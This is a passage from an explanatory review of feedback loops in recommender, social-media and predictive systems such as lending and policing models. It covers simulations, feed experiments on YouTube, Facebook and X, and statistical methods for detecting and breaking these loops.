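A click is both a user's action and the platform's evidence of what the user likes, so click data alone cannot show which of these loops is at work. Counting clicks can also overstate the recommender's influence. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes someone who visits Amazon to buy winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper might have searched for a hat anyway, in which case the recommender only provided a shortcut. Earlier studies included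 such clicks when they estimated that recommenders generate 10–30% of a site's activity.

### Simulations with fixed and changing tastes

Chaney and colleagues simulated a platform with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived each round. Every user chose one item per round, based on its place in their list and a fairly accurate idea of how much they would enjoy it. After ten rounds without recommendations, the system retrained in each of the next 90 rounds on all the choices so far. The researchers tested four kinds of recommender, based on popularity, item content, friends' choices and matrix factorisation. They compared these with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

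To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If two users have each chosen 60 items and share 30 of them, the overlap is 30/90, or one-third. Users with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers looked for overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced. All four recommenders produced extra overlap, which kept growing as they were retrained, but their recommendations became no more useful. When a recommender was trained only once, the extra overlap was slight and soon faded. Users whose choices had become most like those of the users they were paired with generally lost the most enjoyment compared with ideal recommendations.

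In this simulation, the platform narrows what people choose but not what they like. Hardt's recursion gave a more hopeful result: retraining recovers the true ranking of items. But this result assumes that every item keeps getting outcomes, and items far down a list get few.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change. In the simplest version of their model, a user's interest in an item changes each time the platform shows it:

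next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + c

This has the same form as Hardt's recursion, with 1 + k in place of the feedback strength. Interest therefore settles if k is between −2 and 0 and diverges if k is above 0. For example, if c is 0 and interest starts at 1, ten showings raise it to 2.6 when k is 0.1 but lower it to 0.35 when k is −0.1.

Jiang and colleagues also proved a version in which chance affects each step. Interest almost certainly runs to an extreme, either liking or dislike, under two main conditions. Each step must be limited in size, and once interest is strong in either direction, it must keep moving further that way on average. This holds for any item the platform never stops showing, so the recommender in this model affects how fast tastes run to extremes but not whether they do.

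To compare how fast different recommenders shift a user's interests, the researchers simulated one user and 100 items over 5,000 steps, with five items shown at a time. For many items, a click slightly raised the user's interest and a decision not to click lowered it. For others the effect was reversed, as when a novelty wears off. Every recommender except a random one soon narrowed its selection to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure. A recommender that had exact data on the user's interests drove them to extremes faster than two algorithms that had to learn them by trial and error, so in this case greater accuracy made the loop worse. Adding a little noise to the fully informed recommender sped it up further, because it found items whose appeal grew even faster, but adding more noise slowed it down. A steady supply of new items stopped the drift for the random recommender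 and the two learning algorithms.

The theorem shows what happens if interest reinforces itself, but it does not show that this happens in real people, who often get bored. The model also has only one user, whose interest in one item never affects their interest in another.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated a feedback loop starting from about a million ratings of 3,706 films on the website MovieLens. Three-quarters of the ratings came from 4,331 men and the rest from 1,709 women. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm recommended films, simulated users picked from their lists, and the picks were added to the data for the next round. With all three algorithms tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the mix of genres in men's and women's histories grew much more alike. The women's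 histories drifted further from where they had started than the men's did, and towards the original average for all users, which the men's ratings had largely determined.

Mansoury and colleagues stress that the algorithm's record of women's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. The result also depends heavily on the simulated users choosing films only by their place in the list. A woman who hated war films was as likely to pick a war film at the top of the list as a woman who loved them. Real users would turn down more of the films they disliked, and their refusals would give the algorithm some information about those dislikes.

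The MovieLens data already contained feedback, since the site recommends films based on similar users' ratings. Chaney and colleagues point out that tests on such data favour algorithms like the one that shaped them. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of later research, adds that feedback can enter test data as well as training data. A test on one fixed dataset can therefore miss a bias that grows from round to round. The review recommends tests on live users or simulations of repeated rounds.

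### Bots on YouTube

Critics have often accused YouTube of leading viewers towards extreme videos. Viewing records alone can't show whether it does, because they don't show what the same people would have watched without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts to make this comparison. It took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, including 93 from people who watched far-right videos. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of each history, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations. Of these three, one chose the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

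The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the real person had. The gap was small for people who watched centrist videos and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right ones. The bots' viewing did not become more extreme over time. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer's habits change. Bots that had watched either 30 or 120 far-right videos switched to videos from the history of someone who watched moderate ones. After about 30 moderate videos, far-right videos had almost vanished from the sidebar for both groups of bots. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for bots with the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

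These results count against a strong loop in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. They fit better with the pull towards the majority in Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, a pull that would moderate the viewing of people with unusual tastes. But they don't fit it fully, because the bots that followed recommendations did not consistently end up with more popular videos than the real viewers.

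Bots have no tastes, so they can show what YouTube recommends but not how its recommendations change a person's tastes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap between the real viewer and the bots to the viewer's preferences, but years of earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences. A few leftover far-right videos on the homepage made no difference to a bot following a script, but a person trying to change their habits might click on one. The results also apply only to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm and claimed to have cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%.

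### Turning the algorithm off, and on

Experiments on real users can measure changes in attitudes as well as viewing. In one experiment during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, an institute at George Washington University. The users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

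*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports a second experiment, which cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for a group of the 23,377 Facebook users in the study. As a result, that group saw more posts from the other side and less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not change on any of eight measures, including polarisation and belief in false claims.

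Both experiments weakened an algorithm that people had probably been using for years. If it had already changed their views or led them to follow certain accounts, weakening it for a few months might not undo the change. Gauthier and colleagues could test this on X because about a quarter of their 4,965 American participants were using the chronological feed in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned everyone to the chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks, which switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table compares these people with those who kept the feed they had, in standard deviations.

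| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No clear effect |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | No clear effect |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | No clear effect |
| Party loyalty and hostility to the other party | No clear effect | No clear effect |
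| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | No clear effect |

The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and liberal posts only 3% more often. People switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly those of activists. As a result, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The experiment therefore captured most of one cycle of a behaviour loop, in which the algorithm changed what people saw and their choices then changed what both feeds would show them later.

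Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm has lasting effects, which could explain why switching it off had no effect on X or on Meta's platforms. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they did not switch anyone's algorithm on and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also be easier to influence for reasons the researchers could not observe, although differences in age, education and similar traits did not explain the result. The evidence about followed accounts comes from a small sample. The share of people following any conservative account was 3.7 percentage points higher in one group of fewer than 300 people than in another, a difference of about ten people.

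Party loyalty stayed roughly fixed over the seven weeks, as tastes do in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, but opinions about current events moved by about a tenth of a standard deviation. That is far from the runaway interest in Jiang and colleagues' model, though seven weeks might be too short for it to appear.

### Do the effects last?

Researchers usually need a platform's help to experiment on its features, and Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, note that they rarely get it. A browser extension can reorder posts without that help, after the platform sends them and before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used one to change the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. They targeted posts that expressed hostility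 towards the other party or contempt for democratic norms, which made up about a tenth of the average feed. Moving these posts down reduced how many users saw by 91%, and users then felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. Adding more such posts made other users feel 2.5 degrees colder.

Users also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through feeds with fewer hostile posts, and more when hostile posts were added. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. The change in warmth remained, but that survey came only a day after the experiment ended, so it cannot show whether the effect lasted for weeks.

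In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test, with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five algorithms that gave more space to news, constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees, and reduced a broader index of polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

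The small reduction in polarisation persisted until the last survey, but the new algorithms were still running then. Researchers in the three experiments that included X did not follow people for long after restoring their old feeds. These experiments can show that a feed affects attitudes while it is in use, and Gauthier and colleagues found a way the effects could outlast it, but how long a change in taste lasts remains unknown.

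### Why feeds change more than opinions do

A platform can replace most of a feed overnight, but people's political attitudes reflect years of experience, much of it offline. Politics is also a small part of what most people see. In the 2020 Facebook study, political information and news made up a small fraction of the posts from like-minded sources. Cutting posts from those sources by a third therefore removed little political persuasion.

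The results also depend on what researchers measure. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is too rigid to change in a few weeks, whereas views on recent events are easier to influence. Piccardi and colleagues did change people's feelings about the other party, but they targeted hostile posts directly, and a chronological feed can contain plenty of those. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found a similar immediate effect on Twitter (now X). People thought better of their own political side and worse of the other after reading posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm than after reading posts from a chronological feed. The researchers could not tell whether the effect lasted.

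Some experiments also change only part of what people see. Stray and colleagues' extension worked on desktop computers but not on phones, where most people use social media, so participants could still see the ordinary feed for much of the day. The same change on every device would probably have a larger effect.

Small effects on individuals could still add up to a strong loop if most of the feedback passes through other people. Suppose raising the predicted interest in angry political posts by one unit for every user raises people's actual interest by 0.6. Of this, 0.1 comes from each user's own feed. The other 0.5 comes from creators who make more angry posts because such posts now get more views, and from friends who share them. A trial that changes the feeds of a few thousand people detects only the 0.1, because those people are too few to affect what creators make. In Hardt's recursion,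 a feedback strength of 0.1 multiplies the underlying interest by 1.1, but the full 0.6 multiplies it by 2.5.

The numbers are invented, but real trials have this problem. Everyone in such a trial draws on the same supply of posts, so the comparison misses any change the ordinary algorithm has made to that supply, because the change affects both groups. The predictive policing trial in Los Angeles had the same weakness. A trial may also end too soon. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, which is longer than either Piccardi's or Gauthier's experiment ran. Creators may well take longer to change what they make.

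Stray and colleagues expect that their algorithms would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone. They cite experiments in which less polarised people went on to like and share less polarising posts, and evidence that creators change what they make when an algorithm changes what it rewards. They could not measure either effect in their own trial, because each participant's friends and favourite creators mostly kept using the ordinary feeds.

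## How can a feedback loop be detected?

Companies and police forces usually test a model by comparing its predictions with records they already hold. If the model is part of a feedback loop, its earlier predictions helped produce those records, so the test may not reveal the loop.

### Why the usual checks fail

Developers backtest a new model by trying it on old data, but Fybish and Susnjak point out that such data can depend on decisions that followed an earlier model's predictions. In the retraining example, group A's default rate is 10% plus half of the predicted risk. The lender has settled on a prediction of 20%, and 20% of the group default. On these records, a prediction of 20% has a mean squared error of 0.16 and a prediction of 10% has an error of 0.17, so the old prediction does better in the backtest. But if the lender used the lower prediction, only 15% of the group would default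 and that prediction's error would be 0.13.

Calibration can't show whether there is feedback either, because a retrained model is calibrated whether or not its predictions caused the outcomes. Nor can a correlation between successive predictions. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) explains that today's and tomorrow's predictions are almost always strongly correlated, with or without feedback. For example, someone with large debts may get a high risk score two years running only because they still have the debts.

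Changes in the data are just as ambiguous. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) describes a loop as self-fulfilling when cases similar to a given case become more common after the model makes a particular prediction about it. A lender that approves young applicants may well attract more of them, but an advertising campaign could have the same effect. To tell which caused the increase, the lender has to know what would have happened if its predictions had been different.

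### Adding noise to predictions

Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between the model's next prediction and the one it would have made if nobody had used the current one. Nobody can observe both predictions. Switching the model off for a while would help detect feedback, but other software may depend on the model, and engineers may not know how that software should behave without it.

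One way to detect a feedback loop is to add a small random number to each prediction before anyone uses it. This noise has nothing to do with the person or item concerned, so if it is related to the next prediction, the published prediction must have influenced the data. This works even if the developers do not know how the feedback arises.

*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) gives an example from online advertising. A model estimates whether a search has commercial intent, partly from how much advertisers pay for clicks. Another team then uses these estimates to decide how many adverts should compete for each search. More competition raises the price of clicks, which raises the model's next estimate. Noise added to the estimates would reveal this loop even if the other team never mentioned using them, as long as that team saw only the noisy versions.

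If feedback is linear, the slope of a regression of the next predictions on the noise gives the feedback strength:

estimated b = covariance(next prediction, noise) / variance(noise)

If predictions that received an extra 0.1 are followed by predictions 0.05 higher than they would otherwise have been, b is 0.5. With n independent cases, the standard error of the estimate is

standard deviation of next predictions / (standard deviation of noise × √n)

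Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for the next predictions and 0.1 for the noise. With 100,000 cases, the standard error is 0.5/(0.1 × 316), or about 0.016, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.03 on either side of the estimate. This is precise enough to detect a feedback strength of 0.13, the minimum estimate for credit scores among people with derogatory marks. With 1,000 cases, the standard error would be 0.16, and a feedback strength of 0.13 would probably go undetected.

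Much of the variation in the next predictions can be predicted from the current ones, and Wager and colleagues show that removing this part first makes the estimate more precise. If the predictable part accounts for 84% of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is 0.2 and the standard error falls from 0.016 to 0.006, without any extra noise. The true error may be larger than these formulas give if the cases are not independent, for example when a factory closure affects many borrowers in one town.

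Adding more noise also improves precision but makes the published predictions worse. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions for 100,000 items, estimating the feedback each week and subtracting it from the next prediction. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 worked well. With 0.1 the corrections were erratic, and with 1.3 the early predictions were poor and later ones were hardly more stable.

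Wager and colleagues ran a pilot on a classifier that a search engine was using and was about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. They took around 100,000 data points from its historical logs, fitted the model on half of them and added artificial feedback to the other half. To add the feedback, they used about six rules that randomly raised some of an item's features in the next period if its last prediction had been above a cut-off. Over five simulated periods, with noise of 0.1, the method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, although the researchers had specified in advance where the feedback might jump.

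The pilot was a demanding test because the artificial rules broke one of the method's assumptions, that feedback depends only on the published prediction and adds to what the next prediction would otherwise have been. But the pilot does not show that the search engine had a feedback loop of its own, because the researchers added the feedback themselves.

The method also assumes that only the latest prediction matters. If a lender cuts a borrower's credit limit and the borrower defaults two years later, comparing one month's predictions with the next month's will not reveal the effect. The method cannot detect an effect that is the same for everyone. If introducing credit scoring made every borrower two percentage points more likely to default, borrowers with high and low noise would be equally affected.

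Sometimes an accident supplies the noise, as the 14-day rule for credit inquiries did by shifting people's scores without changing their finances.

### Assigning predictions at random before deployment

An organisation can also look for a behaviour loop before it starts using a model. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes giving each person a high or low prediction at random, acting on it as usual, and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. Comparing borrowers whom loan officers had rated as high and low risk would not work, because the officers based their ratings on real differences that could themselves explain the outcomes.

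The paper gives a formula for the number of people needed in each group. If α₀ is the share who have the outcome after a low prediction and α₁ the share who have it after a high one, then at the usual 5% significance level

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

In the postcode example, the surcharge raised the default rate from 15% to 20%. The formula gives a minimum of 444 borrowers per group, but a trial of that size would detect the effect only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the lender would need about 900 per group.

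Smaller effects require much larger trials to detect. If the surcharge raised the default rate only from 20% to 21%, the trial would need at least about 12,500 borrowers per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects that a given budget cannot detect a "region of indistinguishability". A lender that finds no effect in a small trial therefore cannot conclude that it has no feedback loop.

Their test also assumes that predictions affect everyone similarly. If a high-risk label made some borrowers default and frightened others into paying on time, the two effects could cancel out. Making predictions at random is also much more intrusive than adding a little noise to them. Few hospitals would choose at random which patients receive palliative care instead of treatment that might save them.

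### Three successive models

Hardt shows how to estimate the feedback strength without randomising anything. In the retraining recursion, each change in a group's prediction is b times the previous change. Three successive predictions are therefore enough:

b = (third prediction − second prediction) / (second prediction − first prediction)

For example, the lender that began with a baseless prediction of 0.60 for group A moved to 0.40 and then 0.30. The second change (−0.10) was half the first (−0.20), so b is 0.5. The stable signal is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.10, which together with b determines where the prediction will settle. If the lender penalises large predictions, it must multiply the ratio of the changes by 1 + δ to get b.

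The calculation works only if nothing else changes. Suppose a lender's predictions do not influence its borrowers, but a recession raises the default rate from 10% to 12% and then to 13%. The retrained model's predictions follow these rates, and the ratio of the two changes is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, the same as in the example with strong feedback. Hardt acknowledges that the method cannot isolate b if the stable signal or the feedback strength drifts.

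The formula also works poorly for a loop that has nearly settled. As group A's prediction moves from 0.205 to 0.2025 and then to 0.20125, the changes are far smaller than the standard error of a default rate based on 1,000 loans, which is about 0.013. Once the prediction stops moving, the formula divides zero by zero. A lender that has retrained the same model for years would have to change the model's predictions deliberately to detect a loop this way.

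*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses such disturbances to work out how uncertain a retrained model is. If unusually many people default in one year by chance, the lender's next prediction will be too high, which will cause extra defaults the following year. Sampling errors therefore carry over from one round to the next, and ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this. In the recursion with b = 0.8, the accumulated error is eventually 1.67 times as large as the error from a single round, so an interval meant to contain the stable prediction 95% of the time would contain it only about 76% of the time.

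### Performative power and search results

Outsiders, such as regulators, rarely have access to a company's models, but they may be able to measure how much the company can change people's behaviour. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this as

P = max over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a person's current data, such as how long they watch a type of video, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the company took action f. dist measures the difference between them. Performative power is the largest average change that the company could cause with any available action.

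An investigator doesn't have to test every action, because the effect of any one sets a minimum for the company's power. They also don't need to know how the algorithm works or what the company is trying to achieve. In the paper's theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, while two companies that offer perfect substitutes can have none. A small lender in a competitive market may therefore have less reason to worry about its own feedback than a dominant platform.

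*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) applied the idea to online search. The European Commission had fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results, and the dispute was partly about how much this affected web traffic. The researchers built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the user saw them. Over five months, 85 volunteers used it in their everyday searches and made 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

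When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of searches in which people clicked on Google's top choice fell from 43% to 24%. Moving that result down two places reduced the share by 27 percentage points. Whichever result came first received the most clicks on average, so a search engine that ranked results purely by clicks could have kept any of the tested orders, which means they were all close to performatively stable. Quality still mattered, because Google's top choice received more clicks in first place than other results did there.

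The experiment assumed that rearranging the results of one search did not affect how people behaved in later searches. Partly for this reason, the researchers made only small changes. The Commission had to stop its own experiment on Bing after a week because the quality of the results suffered. The researchers had also recruited the volunteers personally, though the Commission reported a similar effect for British users when a result moved down two places.

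This evidence shows that a ranking strongly affects clicks, which is half of a feedback loop. It does not show the other half, how much those clicks affect the next ranking, which only Google could measure. It also does not show whether people's interests changed, since someone may click on the first link because it is the most convenient.

### Estimates from existing logs

A company that doesn't want to run an experiment may still have records of its past predictions and the outcomes that followed. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, investigated when such records are enough to estimate how predictions affect outcomes. They trained a second model to predict each person's outcome from the person's features and the prediction the person received. The company can then enter a different prediction and see how the expected outcome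 changes.

A feedback loop is hard to detect because most models always give the same prediction to people with the same features. Suppose a lender's predicted risk rises by one percentage point for every $1,000 of debt, and the default rate rises at the same pace. The extra defaults could come entirely from the debts, entirely from the higher interest that the lender charges based on its predictions, or from both. More records of the same kind would not help separate these causes, because debt and predicted risk always rise and fall together.

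The paper describes three conditions that can break this link. The first is randomness in the predictions, which a company may already have added for privacy or fairness. The second is rounding. If borrowers with estimated risks of 14.9% and 15.1% fall into different bands, and the true risk rises smoothly with debt, a jump in defaults at the boundary must come from the bands. The third is a model that is more complicated than the behaviour it predicts. For example, it might have picked up random patterns in its training data and so give two very similar neighbourhoods risks of 12% and 18%. If their default rates later differ in the same way, the predictions probably caused the difference.

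The last two conditions rely on an assumption instead of an experiment. A jump at 15% would be misleading if a government benefit ended at the same level of debt, and the two neighbourhoods might differ in a way that itself affects repayment. The method also fails if something missing from the logs, such as a loan officer's private impression of the applicant, affected both the prediction and the outcome. It also assumes that a prediction changes the outcome but not the person's features, so it is unsuitable for loops in which a refusal damages a credit file.

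Many companies could not try the method because they store features and outcomes but not predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore stress that companies should record predictions when they collect data. Without them, a company may badly misjudge how a new model will perform. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that the resulting error grows with the difference between the old and new models' predictions and with the strength of the feedback. For squared error, doubling the feedback strength quadruples the extra error.

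### Data that the model cannot influence

None of these methods reliably distinguishes a recording loop from a behaviour loop. If noise in a crime forecast raises the next forecast, there may have been more crime, or officers may just have found more of it. An investigator also needs a measure of the behaviour that doesn't depend on the model's decisions.

For crime, this could be a survey of victims. In the example of two districts with equal theft, where police recorded 30 thefts in one and 10 in the other, the survey would show that police recorded a larger share of thefts in the first district. It would not show why, because police may have watched that district more closely long before they had a model. The case for a recording loop is much stronger if the recorded figures become 36 and 8 after the software moves patrols to the first district, while the survey finds no change in theft.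 If the survey also found that theft had risen in the first district, something would have changed people's behaviour, though not necessarily the patrols.

Surveys are often too small for this purpose. If 5% of residents are victims of theft each year and a survey reaches 1,000 people per district, the change from one year to the next has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the survey could easily miss a 20% rise in theft. Victim surveys also miss offences such as drug possession. Reports to the police are a poor substitute because reporting rates vary between areas.

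The clearest test would combine independent data with randomisation. A police force could randomly raise or lower the forecast for each square on its map, then compare police records and ambulance data between the raised and lowered squares. If extra patrols increased recorded assaults but not injuries treated by ambulance crews, the loop would be in how assaults are recorded. If injuries also rose, it would be a behaviour loop. If injuries fell while recorded assaults rose, the patrols would be preventing violence.

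A lender can use a borrower's repayments to other lenders as the second measure, as long as the same score does not affect how those lenders treat the borrower.

### Simulation before deployment

Before building a system, developers can at least find out whether a loop is plausible. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. A developer specifies possible designs for the system, a measure of fairness and a range of assumptions about how its decisions affect people or records. The tool simulates many combinations and uses a regression to identify which choices affect fairness most.

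She and her colleagues tried it on lending, policing and opioid risk scores, which doctors use to judge whether a patient is likely to become addicted. Patients with complex conditions may get inflated scores. If doctors then refuse them adequate pain relief and they visit more doctors to find it, their scores can rise further.

| System | Combinations of settings | Simulated histories | Most influential setting | Share of variation it explained |
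|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | 6,844 | The lender's rule for approving loans | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | 1,780 | The type of machine-learning model | 97% |
| Policing | 105 | 2,304 | The share of crimes discovered outside hot spots | 69% |

In the lending simulations, a rule that maximised profit led to smaller racial gaps in approval over time than a rule meant to give people who would repay an equal chance of a loan. In the policing simulations, the average difference in over-policing between districts grew from 0.7% to 21.5%.

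The policing result depends on an assumption that officers discover 80–100% of crimes around hot spots and only 20–50% elsewhere, so the simulation had a strong recording loop built in. The ranking of settings also depends partly on the ranges that developers choose, because a setting that hardly varies cannot explain much. She and her colleagues reply that the simulated environment does not have to be accurate if the aim is to learn which factors deserve attention. The policing simulations suggest that a police force should find out how much crime it misses outside hot spots, but they are not evidence that a loop exists.

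### Loops that run through a group

Group proxies need a different kind of experiment. Suppose a model sets the predicted risk of everyone in a neighbourhood to the neighbourhood's default rate from last year. Before setting surcharges, the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points to the predicted risk of each of the 10,000 residents. The noise averages out, so it moves the neighbourhood's mean prediction by only about 0.02 points. Next year's prediction therefore hardly changes, and it is the same for every resident, whatever noise they received. A regression of next year's predictions on the noise would estimate a feedback strength close to zero, even if raising everyone's prediction by ten points would raise the default rate by five.

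The lender can solve part of the problem by comparing residents' outcomes instead of their next predictions. Residents with high noise pay larger surcharges and default more often, so the lender can infer what would happen if it raised everyone's surcharge. But this inference is sound only if each person's outcome depends only on their own surcharge. If the surcharges leave residents with less to spend in local shops, and some shop workers then default, the comparison will not reveal this harm because it affects people with high and low noise alike.

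The two effects can be written separately:

average outcome = s + b_own × own prediction + b_group × average prediction in the group

An experiment that randomises individuals estimates b_own. To estimate b_own + b_group, the lender has to choose a random amount for each neighbourhood and move the predictions for everyone there up or down by that amount. Randomising individuals alone would understate the loop whenever b_group is positive, just as trials of social media feeds miss feedback that passes through friends and creators.

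An experiment that randomises groups needs many of them, because each group counts as a single case. Suppose default rates vary between neighbourhoods with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the lender shifts each neighbourhood's predictions by a random amount with a standard deviation of two points. With 100 neighbourhoods, the standard error of the feedback strength is 0.05/(0.02 × 10) = 0.25, so even a strong loop of 0.5 would be hard to detect, even if the neighbourhoods contain a million borrowers in total. If adjusting for last year's default rates reduces the unexplained standard deviation to one point, the standard error falls to 0.05, and 100 neighbourhoods are enough.

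The lender can run the experiment without raising anyone's surcharge by lowering the predictions by different random amounts, since the estimate depends only on how the amounts vary. It has to continue the experiment through at least one round of retraining. It also has to fit each neighbourhood's next prediction to that neighbourhood's own data. Otherwise, changes in one neighbourhood would affect the others through the shared model, as could have happened in the Los Angeles policing trial.

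Some groups are hard to separate in an experiment. Most people who shopped where Kevin Johnson did also shopped elsewhere, so changing the predicted risk of Wal-Mart customers would also have affected many Amazon and Starbucks customers. In Hardt's most general equations, predictions about one type of person can influence outcomes for another, and measuring these effects would take many more experiments. A platform whose creators have a worldwide audience may have no separate groups to randomise, except perhaps speakers of different languages.

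The table matches each method to the loops it can find.

| Method | Recording loop | Behaviour loop | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in individual predictions | Yes | Yes, but it looks the same as a recording loop | Slow effects and effects that pass through groups |
| Random predictions before deployment | Only if they change what gets recorded during the trial | Yes | Small effects and effects that cancel out |
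| Three successive models | Yes, if conditions stay constant | Yes, if conditions stay constant | Loops that have already settled |
| Experiments on search results or feeds | First half only, by measuring clicks | First half only, by measuring later behaviour | How the new data affect the next model |
| Logs of past predictions | Yes, if recorded outcomes respond to predictions | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Changes in people's features |
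| Independent data, such as victim surveys | Yes | Only in combination with randomisation | Small changes |
| Simulation | Shows only that one is possible | Shows only that one is possible | Anything the developer did not assume |
| Randomising whole groups | Yes | Yes, including effects between group members | Effects that cross group boundaries |

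## What breaks a loop, and what does it cost?

The remedy depends on the kind of loop. In a recording loop, the records are misleading, and an organisation can improve them by gathering outcomes that its own decisions would otherwise hide. In a behaviour loop, the records are accurate because people do behave as the model predicted, so the organisation has to change how it treats them.

### Exploration

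Exploration means making some decisions against the model's recommendations to learn outcomes that would otherwise go unobserved. For example, a lender can approve a few applicants its model scores as too risky, and a police force can patrol places its software ranks low. Patrolling those places also lets the force correctly down-weight the incidents its officers discover.

How much to explore depends largely on how many mistakes the organisation can afford. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, start from the share of bad loans that a lender will tolerate. Their algorithm treats an applicant as familiar if the lender has seen enough outcomes for people of the same type. It applies the latest model to familiar applicants and approves some of the others at random. If the lender approves n familiar applicants, of whom a share d will default, and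 wants no more than a share c of all its loans to default, the number of exploratory loans is

n × (c − d)/(1 − c)

Suppose the lender approves 850 familiar applicants, 10% of them default, and its limit on the overall default rate is 15%. It can make 850 × 0.05/0.85 = 50 exploratory loans. Even if all 50 default, the total is 135 defaults in 900 loans, or 15%. A lender whose ordinary loans default at 15% can't make any exploratory loans without risking going over the limit.

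Everyone has some chance of approval, so there is eventually data on each type of applicant. Keswani and colleagues proved that the model's performance then approaches that of the best model that respects the same limit. Their proof requires more applicants per round as the number of types grows, and that number can be very large.

The researchers tested the algorithm on two datasets. One covers about 251,000 Californians, and the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The other contains 1,000 German credit records. They made the first dataset's starting data unrepresentative by keeping 90% of the high earners and 10% of everyone else. A correct approval earned 200 and a mistaken one lost 500. The table shows average revenue per round, in thousands, and the share of approvals that were mistakes.

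| Method | Income data: revenue | Income data: mistakes | Credit data: revenue | Credit data: mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration with a limit and fairness rules | 74.1 | 15% | 8.8 | 11% |
| Retraining without deliberate exploration | 71.1 | 14% | 8.7 | 13% |
| Some chance of approval for everyone, no limit | 44.9 | 12% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Adjusting the cut-off as data arrive, no limit | −14.7 | 35% | −1.7 | 29% |
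| Ideal model trained on everyone's outcomes | 75.7 | 14% | 9.7 | 15% |

Exploration with a limit cost little revenue, which came within about 2% of the ideal on the income data. It also gained little over ordinary retraining. The difference of 3.0 was well within the standard error of about 12, and on the credit data the two methods were almost level. The benefit for fairness was clearer. On the income data, the gap in approval rates between qualified Black and white people averaged 6 percentage points with exploration and 11 without, though these figures are uncertain too. The simulations assumed that the population never changes and that the lender sees every outcome before the next round, but real loans take years to repay.

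### Who pays for the mistakes

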